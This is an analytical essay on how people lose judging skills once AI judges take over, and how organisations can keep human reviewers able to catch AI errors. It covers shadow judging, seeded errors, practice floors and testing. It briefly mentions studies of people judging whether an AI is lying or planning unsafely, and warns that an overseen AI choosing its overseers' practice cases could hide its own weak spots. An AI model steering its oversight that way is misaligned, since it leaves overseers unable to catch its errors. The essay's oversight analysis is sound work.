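Someone who calls a handover irreversible may mean that recovery is impossible, too slow, or more expensive than anyone is willing to pay for.

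Neither AccComp nor Fogbank involved a skill that was impossible to recover. Fogbank came closer, with few records and almost no experienced staff left, but the agency still succeeded. For recovery to be impossible, an organisation would probably have to lose its skilled people, its records and any independent way of telling right answers from wrong ones. The last loss is the most worrying when AI does the judging. People can rediscover a method by trial and error if they can tell when they have succeeded, but if the AI's verdict has become the only standard, they have nothing independent to check their attempts against.

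The evidence better supports a slow recovery, since AccComp needed about two years. If the software company took as long, its engineers would have about 12,000 code changes to review in that time, at the old rate of 120 a week. The company would have to release them with poor review, hold them back or pay outsiders to review them. Its survival would depend more on who could judge the code in the meantime than on how fast its engineers relearned the skill.

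Case studies are least likely to cover organisations that found recovery too expensive to attempt. Tax law gave AccComp little choice but to get its figures right, and the Navy needed its warheads. If AccComp's managers had given in to their accountants and restored the automation, the skill would have stayed lost even though the company was able to recover it, and nobody would have had much reason to write about the decision. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow that companies are usually reluctant to talk about such failures and that his team was lucky to get access. The known recoveries therefore come from organisations that had strong reasons to try, and we can't infer from them how many others kept the automation because recovery was too expensive.

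## What does it cost to keep people judging, and when is it worth paying?

AccComp's accountants needed about two years to get a skill back, so an organisation might do better to keep its people in practice from the start, which means giving them cases to judge. If their verdicts count, the organisation loses accuracy wherever the AI judges better than they do. If the AI's verdicts count and people judge only for practice, the organisation pays for hours of work that don't affect any decision.

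### How far ahead AI judges are

The accuracy lost by keeping people judging depends on how much better the AI is, which varies widely between tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 522 support cases. Both judged whether a summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised and matched the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers. The AI, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beat the majority vote of three human passes on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

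*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on how language models work internally, tested whether AI judges could stand in for graduate students. On one task, the AI scored 0.89 for agreement with the rest of the group, and the students scored 0.81. On the other, their scores were almost equal. The test had only 50 items per task, and agreement with a group of students doesn't show that a judgment is correct.

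*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found more mixed results. People and language models labelled how TED speakers express approval or disapproval, and a senior linguist provided the standard. The models beat non-expert annotators on only some categories.

These studies compared AI with students or hired annotators, who are easier to beat than experienced professionals. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared a commercial AI with five radiologists on first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The radiologists were right 85.0% of the time and the AI 80.8%. The two caught cancers about equally often, but the AI raised more false alarms. A hospital in that position would lose some accuracy if it stopped having people read the mammograms.

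### Adding a person to a better AI usually lowers accuracy

Having people reach verdicts together with AI might keep them in practice, but on average these teams do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

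The same researchers published a meta-analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a similar pattern. Margondai and colleagues report that human-AI teams beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022 and 2023 studies in that meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the losses might be disappearing. The new analysis, which draws on more recent and almost entirely different studies, still shows losses.

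The 0.35 figure probably overstates the loss a little. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the AI, and that better result may have been partly luck. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the AI's lead over people was largest in decision tasks, which are the closest to judging, and small in tasks where people create something. An organisation that installed an AI judge because it is more accurate should therefore expect worse verdicts if a person can overrule it, unless the organisation knows which cases to give that person.

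One option is to give people only the cases the AI is least sure about, which raised accuracy in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. Between five and six people rated each of the 280 sentences, at an average of 25 sentences an hour per person, so the extra checking took about 61 hours. It produced about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for roughly every two hours of work. This arrangement also gives people practice.

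That result has been hard to repeat on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. They chose tasks that are hard for AI models, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

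However, it was hard to tell which items to give to people and which to the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, AI model and confidence measure for deciding whether people or the AI should judge each item. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two alone. Showing people the AI's suggestions did not help either. Without suggestions, groups were right on 36.7% of the items that one AI model got wrong, but on only 20.6% when they saw that model's three leading answers. The participants earned $15 for about an hour's work, and trained auditors might do better.

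### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation needs 100,000 verdicts a year. The AI judge gets 2% of them wrong, and practised people get 8% wrong. To keep its people in practice, the organisation gives them a random 10% of the cases and treats their verdicts as final. They make 800 errors on those 10,000 cases, and the AI would have made 200, so this adds 600 errors a year.

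Now suppose the AI judge fails and people have to give all the verdicts for six months. Practised people make 4,000 errors on those 50,000 cases. People who have had no practice for years err on 20% and make 10,000. Practice has saved 6,000 errors, ten times its yearly cost, so it pays if the chance of such a failure is higher than 10% a year. In general:

break-even chance = f × (h − a) / [t × (u − h)]

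Here f is the share of cases people judge for practice and t is the length of the failure in years. The error rates are a for the AI, h for practised people and u for unpractised people. The number of verdicts cancels out.

| Change to the example | Errors added each year | Errors saved in a failure | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6,000 | 10% |
| The AI errs on 0.5% of cases | 750 | 6,000 | 12.5% |
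| Practised people err on 4% | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| Unpractised people err on 12% | 600 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Unpractised people regain their skill steadily over the six months | 600 | 3,000 | 20% |
| The failure lasts one month | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Practice on 2% of cases is enough | 120 | 6,000 | 2% |

Whether to keep people judging depends most on how much worse they get without practice and how little practice is enough to prevent that. Hardly anyone has measured either. Practice is well worth the time if a small amount preserves most of a skill, but not if the skill would fade only slightly without it, as may have been the case among the Norwegian endoscopists.

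The example also leaves out two benefits of practice. First, an AI judge may get worse without failing outright. If its error rate climbs to 15%, practised people can take over and make 4,000 errors in six months, where the AI would have made 7,500. Unpractised people would make 10,000, so an organisation that had only them would do better to keep the faulty AI until its error rate passed 20%. Second, practised people may notice sooner that something is wrong. If the AI's error rate has risen to 20%, each month earlier that they take over prevents another 1,000 errors.

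However, the example assumes that the organisation has enough people. At ten minutes a verdict, judging everything for six months would occupy about ten people full-time, while the yearly practice takes only about one person's time. To have enough skilled judges to keep up, the organisation would need to spread the practice over many employees and be able to pull them off other work.

### Shadow judging costs hours instead of errors

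The 600 extra errors occur only because the people's verdicts count. Shadow judging the same 10,000 cases would avoid them and take about 1,670 hours of work a year, or one full-time job.

If the yearly chance of a failure is 10%, practice prevents an average of 600 errors a year, so preventing each error takes about 2.8 hours of practice. If the chance is 2%, it takes about 14 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error. It is not worth 14 hours to prevent a wrongly approved change to a button's colour, but it probably is to prevent a missed tumour.

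Shadow judging also audits the AI. If people and the AI make errors independently, they will disagree on about 970 of the 10,000 cases, and the AI will be wrong in about 184 of those. If an investigator needs an hour to settle each disagreement, the organisation can correct those 184 verdicts with another 970 hours of work. Shadow judging would then make the verdicts more accurate even in a year when nothing fails.

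This would cost the made-up software company little. It made about 6,000 changes a year before coding agents multiplied them, and judging 10% of those would take about 100 hours a year, with each of the twelve engineers judging about one change a week. Expert time can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that having an oncologist label cases costs up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. At that top rate, labeling 10,000 cases a year would cost about $830,000 at ten minutes a case and $10 million at two hours.

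In some professions, the hours are hard to find even when there is money to pay for them. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and forecasters expect the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Two people already read each mammogram in the national screening programme. If a radiologist spends a morning on readings that don't affect anyone's care, other patients wait longer.

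AI can free some of that time. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that AI cut the reading workload by 33.5% in Denmark's screening programme and by 44.3% in a Swedish trial, and that both found more cancers per thousand women. If the Swedish clinics spent a tenth of their old workload on practising reading without AI, they would still keep about three-quarters of the reduction. Radiologists remained involved in both, so the results don't show how well AI would have done alone.

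Keeping a person involved can even be cheaper. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled AI reading with and without a radiologist to arbitrate. AI alone might detect more cancers but led to higher costs afterwards. The version with a radiologist had the best balance of benefit and cost, even without counting any value in keeping radiologists skilled.

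Shadow judging is also harder to arrange when judging is part of doing the task. A hospital can have someone read a scan twice, but it can't easily repeat a colonoscopy, because patients expect only one examination.

### Why a better checker leaves a smaller reserve

The break-even example fixes the amount of practice at 10%. Gan and Gan instead let an organisation choose how much practice to pay for, and work out how that choice changes as its automated checker improves. Their results come from a simulation with illustrative settings.

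In the model, a worker without special training can tell faulty work from sound only slightly. Human skill and the checker each add further evidence. Measured as the square of the sensitivity index d', the three contributions simply add up:

d'² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The weakest checker contributes 2.25 and the best contributes 16. When the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero. The table uses the formula, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, to show how many more errors the organisation catches if human skill rises from 2 to 3.

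| Situation | Errors caught with skill 2 | Errors caught with skill 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |
| Weakest checker working | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Best checker working | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

Extra human skill helps equally in a failure, whichever checker the organisation had. On an ordinary day, it adds 7.5 points alongside the weakest checker and almost nothing alongside the best. An organisation that weighs both ordinary days and failures therefore maintains less skill when its checker is better.

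Gan and Gan simulated organisations that count the full harm of every missed error. In their simulation, human skill fades by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is out of action 20% of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. The figures are for what happens when the checker fails after a long stretch of working well.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
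|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, staff receive only a little training and do no routine checking for practice. When the checker fails, they catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch.

In the model, this is still the best choice on average. Over a long history of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During failures alone, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% of errors while the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people drift into dependence because they follow recent results, but the managers in Gan and Gan's model foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

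In this model, lost skill can be recovered. Retraining begins as soon as the checker fails, works equally well at any level of skill, and closes most of the gap in ten periods. Skill halves in a little over four periods. But a period has no fixed length, and could be a month or a year.

The main result also rests on an assumption about how skill and the checker combine. Gan and Gan prove that a better checker always makes extra skill less valuable if the organisation tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound cases. Under stricter limits, skill and a weak checker can make each other more valuable, because neither alone gives enough evidence to justify an alarm. Some tools may also need an expert to interpret them, and improving those tools would make the expert more valuable. Gan and Gan propose tests an organisation could use to find out whether its own checker behaves as the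 model assumes.

### Paying for a minimum

An organisation can require that its people always be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided, even if this raises its average cost. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the requirement adds no cost with the weakest or middle checker, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%, which is still well below the 1.203 the organisation would pay with the middle checker.

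A minimum is more practical than the break-even calculation because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a failure is. Experience is little help in making that estimate. A company would have a 73% chance of running an AI judge for three years without a failure if the yearly risk were 10%, and a 94% chance if it were 2%. Someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be, and a strict one is expensive because catching 90% of errors unaided takes about 3.4 times as much skill as catching 50%.

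The minimum skill level must also be high enough to last until new training takes effect. Suppose an organisation needs a skill of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and would wait four periods for new training to have any effect. If it has exactly 1 when the failure begins, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To have at least 1 in all four periods, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. The exponent is three because the organisation uses its starting skill in the first period, before any decline.

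Detecting at least 50% of errors takes a skill of about 2.46 in Gan and Gan's units. By the same arithmetic, an organisation with that minimum would have to start at about 3.37, which would let its people catch about 60% of errors on the first day. A company that tests its reviewers once a year and finds them exactly at the minimum has no spare skill to lose during a long failure. The requirement is lower if trainees are already being prepared, or if judging during the failure restores skill.

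Gan and Gan consider several ways to get through a failure besides relying on human skill. The organisation could tolerate more false alarms, which more than doubles what the least practised staff catch. With the middle checker, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection in a failure from 50.0% to 78.9%. But in 50,000 mostly sound cases, staff would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms instead of 2,500.

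A second checker could take over if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models were more closely correlated (0.60) than the errors of people and a model (0.41), so a second AI is a weaker backup than its accuracy suggests. The organisation could also suspend the work. A software company can hold back releases for a week with little loss, but a hospital cannot stop screening for six months. Where work can be suspended with little loss, the organisation can keep few people in reserve, or even none.

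### Skills that nobody misses

People have given up many skills without regret. Rosenbluth's New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, responded to the Polish colonoscopy study by asking "So what?" He gave the stethoscope as an example. Many doctors would now struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without one, as doctors commonly did in the 1700s, and nobody thinks they should practise. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he says that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine".

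Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, makes the same case from his own career in a Newsweek article, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner 2026). He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to, because they can now deal with many of those complications without opening the patient up.

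Chehade's example challenges the idea that a skill is worth preserving just because it is disappearing. But it is one surgeon's recollection, without figures on how patients fared while the new methods were still poor and the old skill was already fading. He is also judging in hindsight. When he was worrying, nobody could have been sure that the technology would improve enough, so a hospital that stopped teaching open surgery then would have been taking a risk.

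The skills in these examples also differ from judging. A driver who can't read a map still notices when a navigation app has led to the wrong place, and a surgeon whose keyhole operation goes badly can see the bleeding. When an AI judge passes a faulty case, the person who could have noticed may have lost the skill to do so. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial published with the Polish study, raised this objection with Rosenbluth: "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" He added that AI systems learn from data gathered at a particular time and can get worse as conditions change, even if the change is only in the lighting.

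Wachter doesn't think all skills are dispensable either. He told Rosenbluth that skill loss could be dangerous while only some hospitals have AI tools, because a doctor who relies on one may move to a hospital without it. That reason for caution would no longer apply once every hospital had the tools, but Ahmad's still would. Both views could be right, depending on how an organisation would find out that its AI had gone wrong. A lender can let its staff lose the skill of judging applications if defaults eventually reveal the AI's errors, but an organisation needs to keep the skill if only a skilled person can see them.

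### Who bears the cost

The break-even calculation counts errors but ignores who suffers them. In the example, the 10,000 people whose cases go to human judges face an 8% chance of a wrong verdict instead of 2%. They bear that risk so that other people, perhaps years later, get better verdicts if the AI fails. Patients treated by trainees already bear a similar risk, but a supervisor is there to catch the trainee's mistakes. Wachter's remark that the status quo in health care is "immoral" applies here too, because if AI is more accurate, withholding it harms someone.

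Philosophers have a general version of this objection, which Lange calls the track-record argument. If an authority reliably does better than you, you will be right most often if you adopt its verdicts outright, and doing anything less, such as weighing its view against your own, risks making you less accurate. The evidence on teams supports this for single verdicts. Lange rejects the conclusion and thinks people should treat an AI's output as one strong reason among others, partly because this keeps them thinking and so slows the loss of expertise. But he also says people should defer to the AI unless they have a specific reason not to, such as evidence of bias or a case outside the AI's proven range. Someone who follows this rule will usually give the AI's verdict, and whether they stay in practice depends on whether they worked out the case themselves first.

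Shadow judging lets people reason through a case in full to keep their skill, while the person being judged still gets the more accurate verdict. An organisation that can do this has little excuse for imposing 600 avoidable errors a year. Those errors are easier to defend when people can practise only by acting on their own judgment, and when a failure of the AI would do serious harm.

Organisations are likely to pay for less practice than society would want, because they often bear only part of the harm from errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when an organisation uses the middle checker and bears 30% of the harm, its staff keep so little skill that they catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Shadow judging has the same problem. If preventing one error takes 2.8 hours, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm must pay for more than 9 hours to spare itself one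 full error's worth of harm.

An organisation may also count on hiring people whose judging skills other organisations have maintained. But if its competitors also rely on others to do this, fewer and fewer people will keep those skills. And if they all rent the same AI judge, a fault in it will leave them all trying to hire those people at once.

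## Which arrangements keep human judges competent?

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on hiring skilled judges in an emergency has to keep its own people in practice. Regulators have required recent practice in some jobs for decades, and researchers have proposed other arrangements for people who work with AI. Showing that an arrangement works requires measuring how well people judge with the AI off, which few studies have done.

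### Practice floors

A practice floor is a rule that sets a minimum amount of recent unaided practice. The closest existing examples are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations: *Subpart F—Licenses* for nuclear reactor operators, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* for airline pilots and *§ 900.12 Quality standards* for doctors who read mammograms.

| Job | Minimum practice | To return after falling short | Regular test |
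|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 supervised hours on shift | Every year |
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Three more under a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure | Under separate rules |
| Mammogram reader | 960 examinations in 24 months | Up to 240 supervised examinations | None in these rules |

The reactor rules are the most thorough. The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job, and operators could spend much of that time watching automatic systems run the plant. But they also have to rehearse emergencies, which they can do on a simulator that closely reproduces the plant. For example, they rehearse a loss of coolant or electrical power every year and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. Operators who do badly in their tests go into accelerated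 retraining. The plant has to keep records of each operator's training and test answers, so the regulator can check who has practised, which the FAA could not do for hand-flying.

The pilots' rule is much weaker. Pilots can make the three takeoffs and landings in a simulator, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights whose landings have lapsed. The rule doesn't specify how much of each flight a pilot must fly by hand, and most of the long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study would have met it.

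Most of the evidence on how much practice is enough comes from mammography, and it is inconsistent. England requires 5,000 readings a year, Australia 2,000 and the US an average of 480. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between how many mammograms doctors read and the share of cancers they caught. Five others found that busier readers caught more, and one found a curved relationship. According to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*, a European guidelines group suggested between 3,500 and 11,000 readings a year, and readers in Norway did best between 4,000 and 10,000. Above 10,000 they caught a smaller share of cancers, possibly because they were tired or rushed.

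These studies compare different doctors, and good readers may choose to read more. They don't show what happens to a doctor who drops from 5,000 readings a year to 500, which is what we need to know if AI takes over much of the judging.

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who didn't normally read mammograms caught 84% of cancers, and the 21 who did caught 85%. But the seven wrongly flagged 44% of the mammograms from women without cancer, compared with 34% for the others. Their sensitivity index (d'), which measures how well they distinguished mammograms with cancer from those without, was about 1.2 instead of 1.4. A hospital that counted only missed cancers would have seen almost no difference. Radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did no better than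 those who read fewer, while those who received feedback raised fewer false alarms. Feedback may therefore matter more than volume, although the study was small.

The US experience minimum partly made up for the lack of a test for reading mammograms. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed its experience requirements, it noted in the Federal Register (1996) that no national standard or continuing competency test existed.

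A higher minimum would at least give hospitals enough readings to assess each doctor. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a doctor has to read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can be 95% confident that the doctor performs adequately. The US average is 1,777. In one US practice, a year of readings was enough to confirm that doctors weren't recalling too many women, but not that they were finding enough cancers. Cancers are rare. If five in every 1,000 women have one, a doctor who reads 480 mammograms a year sees only two or three cancers.

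None of the three US rules distinguishes practice with automation from practice without it. A radiologist could meet the mammography minimum by agreeing with an AI 960 times. A minimum meant to preserve human skill where AI does the judging would have to count only verdicts that people reach unaided, and employers would have to record those separately.

Keeping engineers in practice could also take a lot of time. If each of the software company's twelve engineers had to review 480 changes a year, they would review 5,760 in total, almost all of the 6,000 changes the company used to make. The AI reviewer would save hardly any work. If only three engineers kept in practice, they would review 1,440 changes, which would take about 240 hours a year in total. Those three could take over all the reviewing at the old rate of 120 changes a week, but not at the 1,200 a week that coding agents might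 produce.

### Seeded errors

Airports have long used seeded errors to check the people who screen baggage. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards displays a message that the threat was not real. The airport can measure how often each screener detects threats that are extremely rare in real bags, and screeners get the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning.

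Screeners look at bags all day, so the practice is better suited to keeping them alert than to showing whether unused skills survive. If people no longer judge anything, an organisation has no human work in which to plant errors. The software company would first have to introduce shadow judging, then add faulty changes to the ones its engineers review. It should plant them only in copies of the code, so that a fault an engineer misses can't reach customers.

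Suppose each of twelve engineers reviews 50 changes a year for practice, and ten of those changes contain planted faults. The group would review 120 planted faults, enough to measure its hit rate to within about five percentage points (one standard error). For a single engineer, with only ten planted faults, the standard error is about 16 points, so the company couldn't tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. A manager who retrained everyone who missed a few faults would often retrain the wrong people.

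Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They classify planted errors as a kind of behavioural monitoring, and warn that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. A measure also tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. If engineers' bonuses depended on catching planted faults, they would learn what planted faults look like.

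Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. An engineer could catch every planted security hole and still miss a new kind of fault, such as one that arises only when two AI-written services interact.

### Judging before the AI's verdict appears

People can also record their own verdict before they see the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. This keeps the AI's verdict from influencing theirs and leaves a record that the organisation can audit. A milder version lets people choose whether and when to see the AI's output.

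The evidence for pre-commitment, such as the studies by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, mostly concerns accuracy on the case at hand. Neither study tested whether people who judged first were still better at judging alone months later. That is a reasonable expectation, since they would work through each case themselves, but a company would have to test it before relying on it.

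Pre-commitment saves no labour, because people spend as long on each case as they would without AI. It can also become a formality if staff hastily enter "pass" to see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the work becomes more complex. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce excessive trust in AI, so staff may push managers to drop the requirement.

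An investigator also has to settle the disagreements, or staff will learn to copy the AI.

### Periods with the AI off

Another arrangement is to have people regularly do the whole task unaided, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that practice helps maintain skill. Pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately by hand, although the researchers did not assign them to practise.

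The Polish colonoscopy study is less encouraging. The doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without the software nearly half the time, far more than any of the proposals would require. If the cause was carelessness and not a change in the patients, more unaided work may not help unless someone also checks how well the doctors do it.

Practising only in easy conditions is another problem. A pilot who flies by hand only when the workload is low, as the FAA advised, gets little practice in demanding conditions. Likewise, if a software company switched off its AI reviewer only during quiet weeks, its engineers would practise mostly on routine changes.

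Staff may also use AI anyway, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did, so the organisation would have to block access during these periods or record screens. If people can judge a case twice, shadow judging prevents these periods from making decisions less accurate.

### Simulation and AI tutoring

Reactor operators practice responding to a loss of coolant on a simulator because causing a real one would be too dangerous. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. This is evidence that simulation can build a skill, but not that it can replace years of routine work. Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not include the range of cases that routine work does.

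Judging is easier to simulate than flying or surgery, because someone who works through a file of old scans or code changes with known outcomes does almost exactly what the job requires. In Catalini and colleagues' model, which gives simulated practice more weight the more realistic it is, such an exercise would count nearly as much as real work. The main difficulty is establishing the right answers. The organisation also has to keep adding new cases, or its staff will stay good at spotting old kinds of faults while missing new ones. Experts have to settle the answers, so the file is easier to build before the handover than after everyone has lost practice.

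AI might help teach newcomers as well. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a system that tracks junior staff's progress and gives them tasks slightly beyond their current ability. An AI would do part of each task or supply a template, then withdraw its help as the juniors improved. The researchers prefer this to having juniors watch AI agents work.

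Tomašev and colleagues did not test their proposal. The trial with the Trio library gives some reason to expect that people would learn more from a tutor that gradually withdraws its help than from an assistant that always answers, but finding out would require testing learners without the tutor. Newcomers may also learn the tutor's mistakes, especially if the tutor is the AI judge they will later have to audit.

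### Tasks that people do only to keep their skill

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a system that divides work between people and AI "should perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. Otherwise, they warn, people may be able to delegate work but not to judge the result. They also propose having experts explain their judgments in detail, or describe in advance how a decision could go wrong, to keep them thinking.

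The proposal resembles a practice floor, except that a system chooses each person's cases and could match them to what that person needs. Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by how serious the consequences are, how easy the result is to check and how easy it is to undo. Tasks that are easy to check and undo would be good for practice, because people would get feedback and their errors would do little harm. But these are often the simplest tasks, and an organisation needs its people most for the difficult ones. It could have people shadow judge the difficult cases instead.

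Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many tasks people should get, and "occasionally" may be too few. In the models of permanent dependence, people who do even 20% of the work end up with far less skill than they started with. Busy managers would also be tempted to cut these tasks, since the loss of skill wouldn't show for months. And if the AI system being overseen also chooses its overseers' practice cases, a flaw in the system could keep them from ever seeing the cases it handles badly. Choosing cases at random, or using a separate system to choose them, would guard against that.

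### Testing whether skill survives

Organisations can find out which of these arrangements works for them by testing people. Gan and Gan propose a method based on d':

1. Name the kind of error people must catch, how quickly they must catch it and what information they would still have if the AI failed.
2. Collect new cases that independent experts have settled, adding planted errors if natural ones are too rare.
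3. Have people judge the cases without the AI, and score false alarms as well as misses.
4. Have them judge comparable cases with the AI, and score the AI alone.
5. Repeat the tests over time, and record how much each person has practised and trained in between.

The cases should include the kind of work people would face if the AI failed. For example, an AI reviewer might fail because the company has adopted a new programming language, and engineers who do well on old code could still struggle with code in the new language.

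The comparison in the fourth step can reveal automation bias because, in Gan and Gan's model, the squared d' values of people and AI add up to the squared d' they should reach together. Suppose the engineers' d' is 1.645 and the AI reviewer's is 2.5. Their squares, 2.71 and 6.25, sum to 8.96, so together they should reach a d' of about 3.0. If they reach only 2.5, the engineers are adding nothing to the AI's verdicts. They may be deferring to it, or they may detect only what it detects. The sum works only if the AI gives a graded score, because a plain pass or fail discards some of its information.

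Repeated tests show how fast skill fades. Gan and Gan first subtract the score of people without special training, 0.25 in their illustration, which leaves the engineers with a skill of 2.46. If the engineers didn't practise and scored 2.09 on a later test after the same subtraction, they would have kept about 85% of their skill. With practice records from many people, a company could also estimate how much skill each hour of practice adds, and therefore how little practice is enough.

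The main obstacle to detecting a decline is the size of the test. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d' is about 0.25, so by testing one engineer twice, the company could reliably detect only a fall of about 1.0 or more. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a fall of 1.0 means catching 16% of faults instead of 50%. If all twelve engineers took both tests, the company could detect an average fall of about 0.3, or from 50% to 38% of faults caught. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 would reduce the standard error for one person to 0.16.

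At ten minutes a case, 200 cases take an engineer about 33 hours, about four times as long as reviewing one change a week for a year. The test is therefore substantial practice in itself, especially if engineers learn afterwards what they missed. This practice helps the company, but it will also make skill appear to fade more slowly than it would among untested people. To find out what happens without practice, a company would have to leave some staff untested until the end.

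Gan and Gan suggest copying the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch rather than on hours worked. The organisation could cut the hours if test scores held steady, and would have to add hours if scores fell. The simulation of a 50% detection requirement showed that the burden of such a rule can be small or fairly large, depending on how good the AI is.

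### What the law requires and what hospitals have done

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a minimum amount of practice without AI. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by noticing anomalies, staying aware of automation bias and overriding the system. Article 26 requires that oversight be assigned to competent people, but doesn't say how they should stay competent. Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how to check that they could manage without the AI. A hospital might therefore argue that it had complied by appointing a radiologist who qualified years ago and has not read a scan unaided since.

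These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Organisations could use that time to test how well their staff judge before AI takes over more of the work, because they can't get that baseline later.

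*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026), an October article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, reports that some hospitals are introducing AI safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. A radiology department could check its safeguards by having each radiologist read 100 abnormal and 100 normal scans without AI once a year. At two minutes a scan, the test would take each radiologist less than seven hours.
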